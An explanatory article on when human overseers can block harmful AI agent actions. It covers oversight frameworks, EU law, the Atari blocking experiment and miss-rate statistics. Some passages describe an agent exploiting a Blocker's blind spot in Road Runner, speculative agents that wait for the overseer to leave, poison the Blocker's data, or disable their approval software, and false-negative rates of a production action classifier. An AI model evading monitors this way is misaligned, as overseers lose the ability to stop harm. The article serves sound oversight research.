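# When Human Overseers Can Reliably Block Harmful AI Actions, and When They Need Large Teams

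## What must a person be able to do to stop a harmful AI action?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person watches what an AI system does and steps in when it causes harm or is about to. An *overseer* is someone an organisation assigns to do this. Oversight has become more urgent with AI agents, systems in which a language model runs commands, edits files, sends messages or spends money on someone's behalf. *Blocking* means stopping a proposed action before it takes effect. An overseer who has to approve or block an agent's actions prevents harm only if they recognise every dangerous action in time and can replace it with something safe.

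Psychologists and engineers studied people who supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production long before language models existed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI systems are harder to supervise than earlier automation because they are opaque, their performance drifts over time, and agents act on their own over many steps. It also warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

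### One action, from proposal to replacement

Take an invented case. A company gives an AI agent administrator rights on its servers, and an engineer asks the agent to free up disk space. The agent finds a very large database whose name begins with "test". Years ago a developer started a trial project under that name, the trial became the real product, and nobody renamed anything. The database holds the company's customer records. From here the events run as follows:

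1. The agent proposes a command that would delete the database. The software around the agent holds the command and waits.
2. The overseer observes it: the command appears on a screen, with whatever context the interface supplies.
3. The overseer judges what the command would do and whether the company could live with the result.
4. The overseer blocks the command or approves it.
5. If the overseer blocks it, something safe has to take its place. The disk is still full and the agent still has its instruction, so it may propose the same deletion again or reach the same end by another route. A safe replacement might be to copy the database to cheaper storage, to ask its owner, or simply to halt.

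People tend to forget the last step because doing nothing is usually safe with a database, though not with a car in the fast lane. In 2017, researchers had people do roughly this overseer's job, blocking a program's dangerous moves while it learned to play video games.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so small failure rates compound. An overseer who gets each of the last four steps right 95% of the time, given that the earlier steps went well, averts the harm only about 81% of the time.

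### Before, during or after the action

In the case above, a person must approve each action before the agent can take it. Companies can also let the agent act without approval while a person watches live and can interrupt it, or have someone read the logs afterwards.

Prior approval can prevent irreversible harm however fast the action runs, because the action does not start until the person has decided. Live monitoring can prevent it only when the harm takes longer to unfold than the person needs to notice, decide and press stop. A person watching an agent delete customer records one at a time over an hour can save most of them, but cannot react in time if a single command deletes them all in two seconds. Later review comes too late to prevent the harm, but it can lead to a repair if a backup exists, and it can stop the agent from doing the same thing again.

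*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses this difference in timing to distinguish control from oversight. *Control* takes place before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. *Oversight* takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them, or give people reasons to avoid them in future. By that definition, the person who blocks the delete command exercises control, although most other writers (and the law) would call it oversight. The distinction matters because oversight can prevent a harm only through some form of control. For example, an alarm that flags the deletion can't prevent it unless someone can then stop it.

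Their distinction is not always clear. They count a person who watches and intervenes in real time as "active oversight", and they concede that a factory line with a human quality inspector could be either one system with a person in the loop or a production process with separate oversight. Their account of when later review is good enough is more useful here. Banks catch some fraud only after the money has moved, which is tolerable because they can often reverse the transaction. Later review does not protect against an action if nobody can reverse it or sufficiently reduce its consequences.

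Manheim and Homewood are also sceptical about the stronger arrangements. They think a person who approves decisions the system has in effect already made adds only the appearance of oversight. They also doubt that anyone can usefully supervise a language model's changes to complex software in real time, since even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will do. They base this on a literature review rather than measurement, but it applies directly to the database case, where the command is short and easy to read but does not indicate its consequences.

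### Misses, false alarms and catastrophic actions

A *miss* is a harmful action that the overseer or an automatic filter lets through. A *false alarm* is a safe action that the overseer or filter blocks or flags. *Prevalence* is the share of reviewed actions that are harmful.

A hypothetical example shows why all three matter. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 commands in a month and 5 of them would do serious damage, a prevalence of 0.05 per cent. An overseer who approves everything without reading is right 9,995 times but prevents none of the damage, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. Another overseer reads carefully, catches 4 of the 5 harmful commands, and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the safe ones, which comes to one miss and about 200 false alarms. About 50 of every 51 commands this overseer blocks are harmless, and the engineers whose work keeps stopping will probably ask for less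 strict review.

Whether one miss is acceptable depends on the action missed. A *catastrophic action* is one that the overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even once. Deleting the customer database might disrupt a company for an afternoon if it has a tested backup, but a company without a backup might not survive. A low average miss rate is little reassurance for catastrophic actions, because the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of actions proposed. If an overseer misses each such action with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1 per cent and 100 catastrophic proposals, the chance is about 63 per cent.

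### Four requirements for the person

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact account of what an overseer needs. It takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and it considers an overseer effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which means that the overseer's actions must make a difference to the risk. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. In the database case, the screen might show a "Block" button after the software has already sent the command to the server. Even if the overseer reads and understands the command and presses the button within a second, the customer records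 are still lost.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide whether and how to intervene. The overseer must recognize the danger, know which interventions are available, and know what each would lead to, though this knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. An overseer who doesn't know that the "test" database contains real customer data lacks epistemic access. An overseer also lacks it if they see the danger too late and interrupt the deletion halfway, not knowing that this will leave the remaining records unreadable.

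Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the overseer's ability to choose any course of action open to them and carry it out. A seizure or severe lack of sleep removes it, and boredom can too. They give the example of a person who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex when a robot is about to injure someone still acts with self-control, so speed alone does not rule it out. The overseer of the database agent might lose self-control on the three-hundredth request of the afternoon and click "Approve" before reading to the end of the line. This decline in attention, when a person has to approve many actions that are nearly all safe, is called *approval fatigue*.

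*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and described that approach as ineffective and frustrating. These are participants' impressions from workshops meant to produce ideas for better interfaces, so they don't show how many errors were missed. But they are limited evidence that checking everything is hard even for people who know the subject.

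The overseer must also have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. They may lack these intentions because of ill will or an ordinary conflict of roles. For example, the person who reviews the delete command has a reason not to look closely if they also run the project that is waiting for the disk space and the deadline is tonight. Sterz and colleagues note that even accountability can backfire, because an overseer who must file a report after every override may let the system's output stand if they doubt that their explanation would convince anyone.

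A single problem can weaken several of the four requirements at once. According to Sterz and colleagues, time pressure reduces both knowledge and causal power. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking, weakens knowledge, self-control and intentions. Of the measures they list, only training can help with all four requirements.

They argue that the first three requirements are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If the account is right, the overseer at the company with the dead "Block" button was not responsible for the loss, regardless of the job description.

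Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each requirement is enough. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective when they are effective enough for the context, but setting that threshold is outside their scope. That is reasonable for a general definition, but it means we cannot use the definition to determine whether a particular overseer will catch the one command in 2,000 that matters. They also say that much of their list of factors that help or hinder oversight still needs empirical research.

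### Preconditions for seeing and for acting

Gaube and colleagues turn these requirements into questions an organisation can ask about a particular job. Their framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, divides the overseer's work into monitoring and intervention. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer collects cues (a confidence score, a broken rule, an unusual output) until the evidence is strong enough to justify stepping in. Three preconditions concern monitoring and two concern intervention.

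| Precondition | What it asks | How its absence lets the deletion through |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Do the relevant cues reach the overseer, and in time? | The screen shows the command but not that customers placed orders in this database an hour ago. |
| Information detection | Does the overseer notice the cues? | The latest order date is on the screen, in small type, 40 lines down a scrolling log. |
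| Information interpretation | Does the overseer read the cues correctly? | The overseer sees the recent orders and takes them for artificial test data. |
| Oversight capability | Does the overseer have the authority, skill, willingness and awareness to act? | The overseer understands the danger, but only a manager's account can block commands, and the manager is asleep. |
| Intervention feasibility | Is there an intervention that is available, affordable and suited to this risk? | The only way to stop the command is to shut down a platform that also runs the company's deliveries, and the overseer hesitates. |

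Splitting "knowledge" into separate requirements is useful in practice because each of the first three failures needs a different fix. Better logging helps with the first failure but doesn't help an overseer who misreads the logs. Adding more information can even make detection worse if it buries the important entry.

Gaube and colleagues also separate layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone halts or overrides a single output. In the systemic layer, developers review behaviour over many tasks and then retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Only the real-time overseer can stop tonight's database deletion, but developers can remove the agent's permission to delete databases so that no overseer has to catch that command in future. An overseer who meets a risk beyond their powers can pass it to another layer. This is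 a form of *escalation*, which means passing an action from software, or from a first reviewer, to a person for decision.

Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and report that it revealed gaps in each. This is some evidence that the categories fit real jobs, but not that overseers who meet all five preconditions miss fewer harmful actions. Gaube and colleagues also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI systems interact, and that such systems may need built-in limits before deployment.

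### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns several of these requirements into legal duties. Its provision on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers "high-risk" AI systems and obliges the companies that build them to make effective oversight possible while the system is in use. The people who oversee the system must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

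- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues compared these five points with their own four requirements, using the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. The wording of the points has not changed since. The powers to override and interrupt match causal power and self-control, and the duties about understanding and interpretation match epistemic access. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart, because the law regulates conduct, not motives. Sterz and colleagues also object that the list names only one of many psychological biases, and that it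 covers the system's output but not its input. The words "safe state" address the replacement, the last step of the database case, at least where halting is safe. The Article sets no limit on how many harmful actions an overseer may miss.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's explanatory preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two to come from the same organisation and to include the person who operates the system. The rule has a wide exception for uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Having two overseers can also weaken the check.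 In their hiring example, which had two formal overseers, Gaube and colleagues saw a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for remote biometric identification or in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amending law postponed it, entering into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Legislators delayed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were running late. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant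 date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent that tidies a company's servers would probably fall outside both groups, so the company still decides whether anyone has to approve its delete commands.

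## What happened when people blocked a learning agent's dangerous actions?

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could block every dangerous move a program tried to make while it learned to play video games. They then trained software to take over the blocking. Their programs have little in common with an agent that runs commands on a company's servers, but the experiment is still useful because the overseers could stop any action before it took effect, and the researchers could count the catastrophes that happened anyway.

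The programs learned by *reinforcement learning*. An agent observes the state of its environment (here the game screen), picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Saunders and colleagues studied the *model-free* kind, in which the agent does not predict the results of its actions. Such an agent has to hit a pedestrian, or do something very similar, before it learns that doing so is bad. This is acceptable in a video game, where agents routinely die millions of times before they play well.

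Training the agent in a simulator would make its accidents harmless. But Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. Having the agent start by copying a careful human makes its first attempts much safer, but any departure from the human's behaviour may be dangerous, and further learning can introduce dangerous behaviour that the human never showed. So they put a person between the agent and its environment to block dangerous actions.

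### The overseer between the agent and the game

Their scheme, Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning, repeats the same steps at every moment of play:

1. The agent observes the state *s* and proposes an action *a*.
2. The overseer sees both and judges whether *a* would be catastrophic in that state.
3. If the action is acceptable, it goes through and the agent receives the normal reward.
4. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action *a\** to the game instead. The agent receives a penalty *r\** in place of the reward that the safe action earned.
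5. The software records the state, the proposed action and the overseer's decision.

Replacing the dangerous action prevents the harm, and the penalty discourages the agent from proposing that action again. The overseer decides case by case what counts as a catastrophe, so nobody has to define it in advance. For example, the overseer lets a car drive too slowly while it learns, because that mistake is tolerable.

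A person cannot keep this up for the tens of millions of frames (single images of the game) that an agent may need. The researchers therefore trained a *Blocker*, a classifier that imitates the overseer's decisions, on the record. Once the Blocker does well on a part of the record held back from training, it permanently replaces the person.

The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. A low threshold means few misses and many false alarms. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting very low and raising the threshold only until the agent can learn the game at all. This makes sense if misses are catastrophic and false alarms only slow the agent down.

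### Results in three games

The overseers were Saunders and Sastry, two of the paper's authors. They watched each game for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so they could keep up. The Blocker then oversaw a further 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Because Atari games contain no real catastrophes, the researchers had to define their own.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | What the Blocker substituted | Outcome |
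|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | "Up", always | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots the barriers that protect it | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so preventing all of them in Pong and Space Invaders was an achievement. The overseen agents still learned to play both games well. In Road Runner the scheme prevented 98 per cent of deaths, but about 100 still occurred in every million frames, and the aim was to prevent them all.

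In a short conference version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that a person labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders, less than 1 per cent of the 5 million the agent needed to reach its final level of performance.

The Pong Blocker also worked on new agents. The researchers tested it on agents with different network designs, one that used a different learning algorithm, and one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every attempt to enter the zone. Evans notes in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, a set of slides that includes a page from a draft of the paper, that the Blocker also stopped some safe moves and that the agent's final score in Pong was slightly worse as a result.

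When an agent responds quickly to blocking, the Blocker gets too few examples of the overseer's decisions to learn from. This happened in Space Invaders, where the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier a few times, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many games it never went near the other two barriers, so the record contained no examples of it shooting them. The researchers estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

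### Why a penalty without blocking was not enough

To test whether the penalty alone would prevent catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues trained a comparison agent whose overseer blocked catastrophes only during the human phase. After that, the agent could enter the forbidden zone and received a large penalty each time it did. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could gain in the rest of the game, so a catastrophe was never worth it.

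This agent could not have avoided every catastrophe, because it had to cause some to receive the penalty. The researchers hoped it would cause a few and then stop. It caused far fewer than an agent with no oversight, but it never stopped completely in any of the three games.

In Pong, the researchers traced the cause to *catastrophic forgetting*, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier as it learns from new experience. ("Catastrophic" refers here to the forgetting, not the harm.) Once the agent avoids the zone, all its new experience is of safe play, and training on that experience gradually overwrites what the network had learned about the zone. Eventually the agent goes back in, receives the penalty and learns to avoid the zone again.

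The researchers blocked the agent's catastrophic actions and counted its attempts. Long after it had learned to play, the agent still attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per game, or roughly one in every 80 games. To test whether these attempts came from the randomness the agent uses to explore, the researchers removed it, but the rate did not fall (it was 0.079). When they kept the randomness and stopped the network from learning any further, the rate fell to 0.003. With both switched off, it was zero. In a separate measurement, a fully trained Pong agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3.

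The blocked agent forgets just as the penalised one does, but its forgetting causes no harm because it does not affect the Blocker, a separate network that has finished learning. This explanation is well supported only for Pong. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward and penalty to plus or minus one, so the penalty could not outweigh what the agent might gain. This makes the comparison between blocking and penalties less fair.

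### How the Road Runner Blocker failed

In Road Runner the player controls a cartoon bird that eats birdseed while a coyote chases it. On Level 1 the bird can easily outrun the coyote, but reinforcement learning agents tend to discover that they can score more by dying. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The agent is therefore rewarded for deaths that the overseer is there to prevent.

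In the researchers' first attempt, the death rate stayed very low for a long time, apart from a few spikes, but after 16 million frames it rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker had learned to prevent the usual ways of dying, but it failed to block these moves because the position looked unlike anything in its training data.

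The agent found the Blocker's error by exploring partly at random and repeating whatever earned points. It was not penalized for deaths the Blocker missed, so it kept all the points it gained. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for *adversarial examples*, inputs that a classifier gets wrong. If exploiting a classifier's error earns points, an agent that keeps exploring will probably find that error. A test on data from early in training would not have revealed the Blocker's error, because the agent had not yet died in this way.

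The researchers then went back to the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker and looked for labels that the overseer had got wrong. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and trained the Blocker again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 20. (The factor of 50 that they also report compares the improved Blocker with no oversight at all.)

The twenty minutes spent checking labels may have improved the results more, for the time it took, than anything else in the experiment. The improvement also means that the two overseers made enough mistakes to matter, even though they had designed the task and the game was slowed down for them. Saunders and colleagues do not report how many labels were wrong, or how many of the errors were misses rather than false alarms. They also do not report what happens when the Blocker is retrained on the uncorrected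 labels, so luck may account for some of the improvement. They cleaned the Space Invaders labels by hand too, which suggests that even one of the perfect results depended on rechecking the overseer's work.

The conference version leaves Road Runner out altogether. Anyone who reads only those three pages will come away with two successes and no failure.

### What the overseer and the environment had to provide

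Saunders and colleagues state some of the conditions for success in the paper, and others appear in Evans's slides and a later interview. The most demanding condition is that the overseer recognises every catastrophic action in time. In *Modular (“agent-agnostic”) Human-in-the-loop RL*, his slides on an earlier version of the idea, Evans lists the assumption that the "human recognizes catastrophic actions before outcome". He also includes "Human can't make mistakes" among the requirements on the human, followed by a question mark.

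The question mark in the slides is justified, but the slides also contain a mathematical result showing that blocking can work even if the overseer is somewhat wrong about every action. If the overseer's estimate of each action's long-run value is off by at most β, there is a blocking rule that never removes the best action and never allows an action more than 4β worse than the best.

One rule that achieves this is to block any action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action is never blocked, because the overseer can underrate it by at most β and overrate a rival by at most β, so its estimate is at most 2β below the highest. Any other action left unblocked has an estimate at most 2β below the best action's. Each of those two estimates can be off by β, so the action's true value is at most 4β below the best action's. The overseer therefore blocks every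 catastrophe if each one is worse than the best action by more than 4β. This guarantee holds only if the overseer's error is at most β for every action. The overseer in the database case might judge thousands of commands almost perfectly and still mistake the customer records for test data, an error far larger than any useful β.

Before a Blocker can take over, its training data must also include every class of catastrophe. In the three games, every class appeared near the start. If a danger first appeared on a later level, the overseer would have to keep working for far longer, and the researchers calculated that the human time required would become impractical in more complicated games. They suggested calling the person back when the agent reaches unfamiliar states.

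The experiment made it easy to provide time to intervene and a safe substitute action. The researchers could slow the game down, which isn't possible with real traffic, and even on a computer, doing so may make learning take too long. In Pong, "up" is always a safe substitute when the danger is at the bottom. In Road Runner, the software made the agent choose again until it proposed an acceptable action. The software never blocked the action that the Blocker scored as least dangerous, so the agent always had a move, even if every available move was deadly.

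The last condition did not come up in the games, because nothing on an Atari screen can affect the person watching it. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says the scheme could still work when the overseer is part of the agent's environment, if the overseer can block any action that harms or manipulates the overseer or the overseer's communication channel. For instance, the agent with administrator rights in the database case could change the settings of the software that holds its commands for approval. One such command, if approved, would make all later blocking impossible, so the overseer has to treat it as catastrophic even though it destroys no data.

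In earlier slides, Evans considers a more capable agent that works out that a person is involved. It might notice when the person leaves, but it would gain nothing by waiting for this if the Blocker then stops the same actions. It could also behave in ways that spoil the Blocker's training data. Evans suggests shutting down an agent that is suspiciously slow to learn, or letting simpler agents explore the same environment and comparing the data. The Atari experiments tested neither proposal.

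### Locally avoidable harm

Blocking also required the harm to be *locally avoidable*, meaning that changing the last action before it is enough to avert it. The researchers chose catastrophes that met this condition. In Pong, the paddle can always move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point doesn't meet the condition, because by the time the ball is about to pass the paddle it is often too late to stop it, and the decisive mistake may lie hundreds of frames back.

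All the catastrophes in the experiment were locally avoidable. The overseers only had to see that one was imminent and supply an action that averted it, which took no skill at the game. To prevent lost points, they would have had to understand Pong well enough to spot a losing position long before the loss. In his slides on the Atari work, Evans gives the example of a truck going too fast on a slippery road, where braking is the right response but it is too late for it to help. He adds that in some Atari games an overseer could prevent all deaths only by playing very well from the start, so he thought the approach was unlikely to work in those games.

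Evans's remedy is a safety margin, where the overseer blocks actions well before they become dangerous. This leaves room for human error and may give the Blocker a simpler pattern to learn. However, it causes more false alarms and requires the overseer to know roughly when a catastrophe becomes unavoidable.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used software to do the looking ahead. They compared two versions of a simulated task in which a puck has to reach a target without entering a black area. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step in both versions. In the first, it can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop in one step. In the second, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from top speed. An overseer who steps in just before the puck reaches the black area will therefore succeed only in the first version.

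When Xu and colleagues reran the 2017 scheme for comparison, it worked with the puck that can stop at once. It did not reliably prevent catastrophes with the slow-braking puck or in three other tasks (a jointed arm that must not touch a bar, and four-legged robots that must stay between boundaries or avoid an obstacle). The two puck tasks differ only in how hard the puck can brake, so their different results are good evidence that local avoidability matters.

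Their own method is *model-based*, meaning that the agent learns to predict how its environment responds. It works as follows:

1. Before each action, the software uses the learned model to project several steps of the agent's intended behaviour.
2. A group of Blockers scores every projected step for danger, and the software averages their scores.
3. If the highest average along the path exceeds a threshold, a planning program searches for a safer sequence of actions.
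4. The agent carries out the first action of that sequence, and the check begins again.

The method had almost no catastrophes in both puck tasks and greatly reduced them in the others. It also differed from the 2017 scheme in its penalties and how it explored, so looking ahead may not explain all of the improvement.

The overseers' job became easier because they only had to label the obstacle itself as unsafe, and the model worked out which earlier actions led there. Labeling took about a tenth of a second per label and three to five hours per task. But someone still had to decide how many steps the model should look ahead, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge takes some understanding of the task. If the model looks 5 steps ahead and the puck needs 13 to stop, the warning comes too late. They also found that the Blocker's performance was sensitive to its settings, and they offer no theoretical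 guarantee. A puck's motion is also easy to learn from practice. Predicting what happens to a company after someone deletes its "test" database would require far more knowledge, and the company would not want a model to learn that from experience.

People can also label recordings afterwards. Evans notes that this lets reviewers handle fast tasks and play the frames backwards from the accident, which helps when the cause is subtle. This review comes too late to prevent the first catastrophes, but it can limit how many follow, and the labels can be used to train a Blocker.

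### What toy games can and cannot show

Other researchers have kept parts of the scheme and changed the person's role. In *Parenting*, Frye and Feige tested a way for agents to learn from human input in small grid-shaped worlds, and limited their claims to environments whose dangers people already understand. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues worked on agents that ask for help only when they need it, so that nobody has to watch constantly. A robot arm might need help, for example, after pushing an object off the table. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler describes a classifier that filters a language model's text. The software keeps drawing new text until the classifier accepts some, which closely resembles making the Road Runner agent choose again.

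Games are useful for testing whether a scheme can work and how it fails. A real company could hardly let an agent run for 16 million steps to see whether its Blocker would eventually fail. The failure in Road Runner is more informative than the success in Pong. In Road Runner, the overseers could see the whole screen, the agent had only a few possible moves, and harm followed within moments. If a Blocker fails under those conditions, there is little reason to trust a similar one to screen server commands. The perfect record in Pong is much weaker evidence that a Blocker would work elsewhere, because a forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen is a very simple danger to recognize.

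The experiment also cannot establish how reliable the overseers were. In Pong they blocked all of the roughly 120 catastrophes the agent attempted in four hours. Even if each attempt was an independent test, zero misses in 120 attempts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss in the next 100 attempts would be 92 per cent. The overseers were also watching for a danger they had invented themselves, and it came up about once every 166 frames, often enough to keep them alert.

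## How often do overseers miss the harmful case?

The two overseers of the Pong agent missed nothing in four hours, but an overseer of a working system may face many more attempts, and less obvious ones. If an overseer misses each attempt independently with probability *m*, the chance of stopping all *N* attempts is (1 − *m*)ᴺ. With a miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance of stopping all of 1,000 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

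To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 1,000 attempts, the overseer would need a miss rate of about 1 in 100,000. Dividing the risk the organisation will accept (here 1 per cent) by the number of attempts gives approximately this rate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an overseer is this good would take roughly 300,000 catches in a row, because a run of *n* catches without a miss shows only that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

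In practice, misses cluster, which changes the calculation. If 99 overseers out of 100 never miss and the hundredth misses everything, the average miss rate is still 1 per cent, but a randomly chosen overseer has a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 1,000 attempts. Clustering offers little protection against an agent that keeps trying. The Road Runner Blocker's fatal misses clustered at the top of the screen, and the agent found that area.

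### Sensitivity and the threshold for blocking

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate two reasons for a miss. The overseer may be unable to tell the harmful action from a safe one, or may have some suspicion but want more evidence before blocking it.

In the standard model, each action leaves the overseer with an impression of danger, which we can write as a number *x*. For safe actions *x* varies around 0 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For harmful actions it varies around a higher value, *d′* ("d-prime"), with the same spread. The distance *d′* is the overseer's *sensitivity*. The overseer blocks whenever *x* exceeds a threshold *c*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, then:

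- the miss rate is Φ(*c* − *d′*);
- the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(*c*).

Take the careful overseer from the database example, who caught 4 of 5 harmful commands and wrongly blocked 2 per cent of the safe ones. Those rates imply a threshold of about 2.05 and a sensitivity of about 2.9. If the sensitivity stays the same, this overseer can miss fewer harmful commands only by lowering the threshold, with these results:

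| Miss rate | Threshold | Safe commands wrongly blocked | False alarms in 10,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.05 | 2% | about 200 |
| 1% | 0.57 | 28% | about 2,850 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.37 | 91% | about 9,140 |

The exact figure in the last row means little because it depends on the extreme ends of the bell curves, where real impressions of danger may not follow the model. But the direction is the same whenever the two curves overlap. To miss only 1 in 100,000 harmful cases while still wrongly blocking 2 per cent of harmless ones, the overseer would need a sensitivity of about 6.3, more than twice what they have.

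To minimise the total cost of errors, an overseer should block a command when the evidence favours "harmful" over "safe" by a factor of at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, where *p* is the prevalence of harmful commands. With 5 harmful commands in 10,000, (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 2,000, so the overseer should lean towards approval unless a miss costs at least 2,000 times as much as a false alarm. Losing a customer database probably costs the company that much more than a delayed command. But the overseer may give false alarms more weight than the company would, because the engineer whose command they blocked complains within a minute.

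Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Missed inaccuracies are easier to count than missed unfairness, because someone can usually establish later whether a classification was accurate, while people who disagree about what is fair will also disagree about how many unfair outputs the overseer missed. For harmful actions, the theory is mainly useful for judging remedies. If a measure makes overseers block more of everything, they will miss fewer harmful actions without getting better at recognising them. Testers can detect this only if they count false alarms as well as misses.

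The same trade-off also applies to software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in the user's place. A fast first stage, which leans towards blocking, stopped 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

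On the bell-curve model, the second stage raised sensitivity from about 2.9 to about 3.6, so the full system distinguishes the two kinds of action better. It misses more harmful actions because its threshold is also much higher. The 17 per cent figure is rough because it is based on only 52 harmful cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it. A user who reads the prompt has an advantage here because they know what they meant.

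### Rare targets, long watches and trusted aids

People miss a larger share of harmful cases when those cases are rare, even if they are no harder to recognise. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task modelled on X-ray screening of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in 10 did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. They also answered "no" faster when tools were rare, which suggests that they gave up the search sooner.

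Later experiments by Wolfe's group indicated that rarity mostly shifts the threshold and leaves sensitivity unchanged. Under the cost formula, someone who treats both errors as equally bad should shift the threshold this way, so the volunteers were not necessarily being lazy. Some of the misses may also have been slips of the finger, since Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found far fewer misses when volunteers could correct their previous answer. An overseer who approves a two-second deletion by reflex has no chance to correct the mistake. Harmful commands in the database example are 20 times rarer than the rarest tools in the 2005 experiment.

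Attention also declines over time. In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key when it took a double step, which happened 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and the rate changed little in the remaining hour. This pattern may not carry over exactly to someone who approves an agent's commands, because each new prompt draws their attention back to the task. The number of prompts may matter more than the hours worked.

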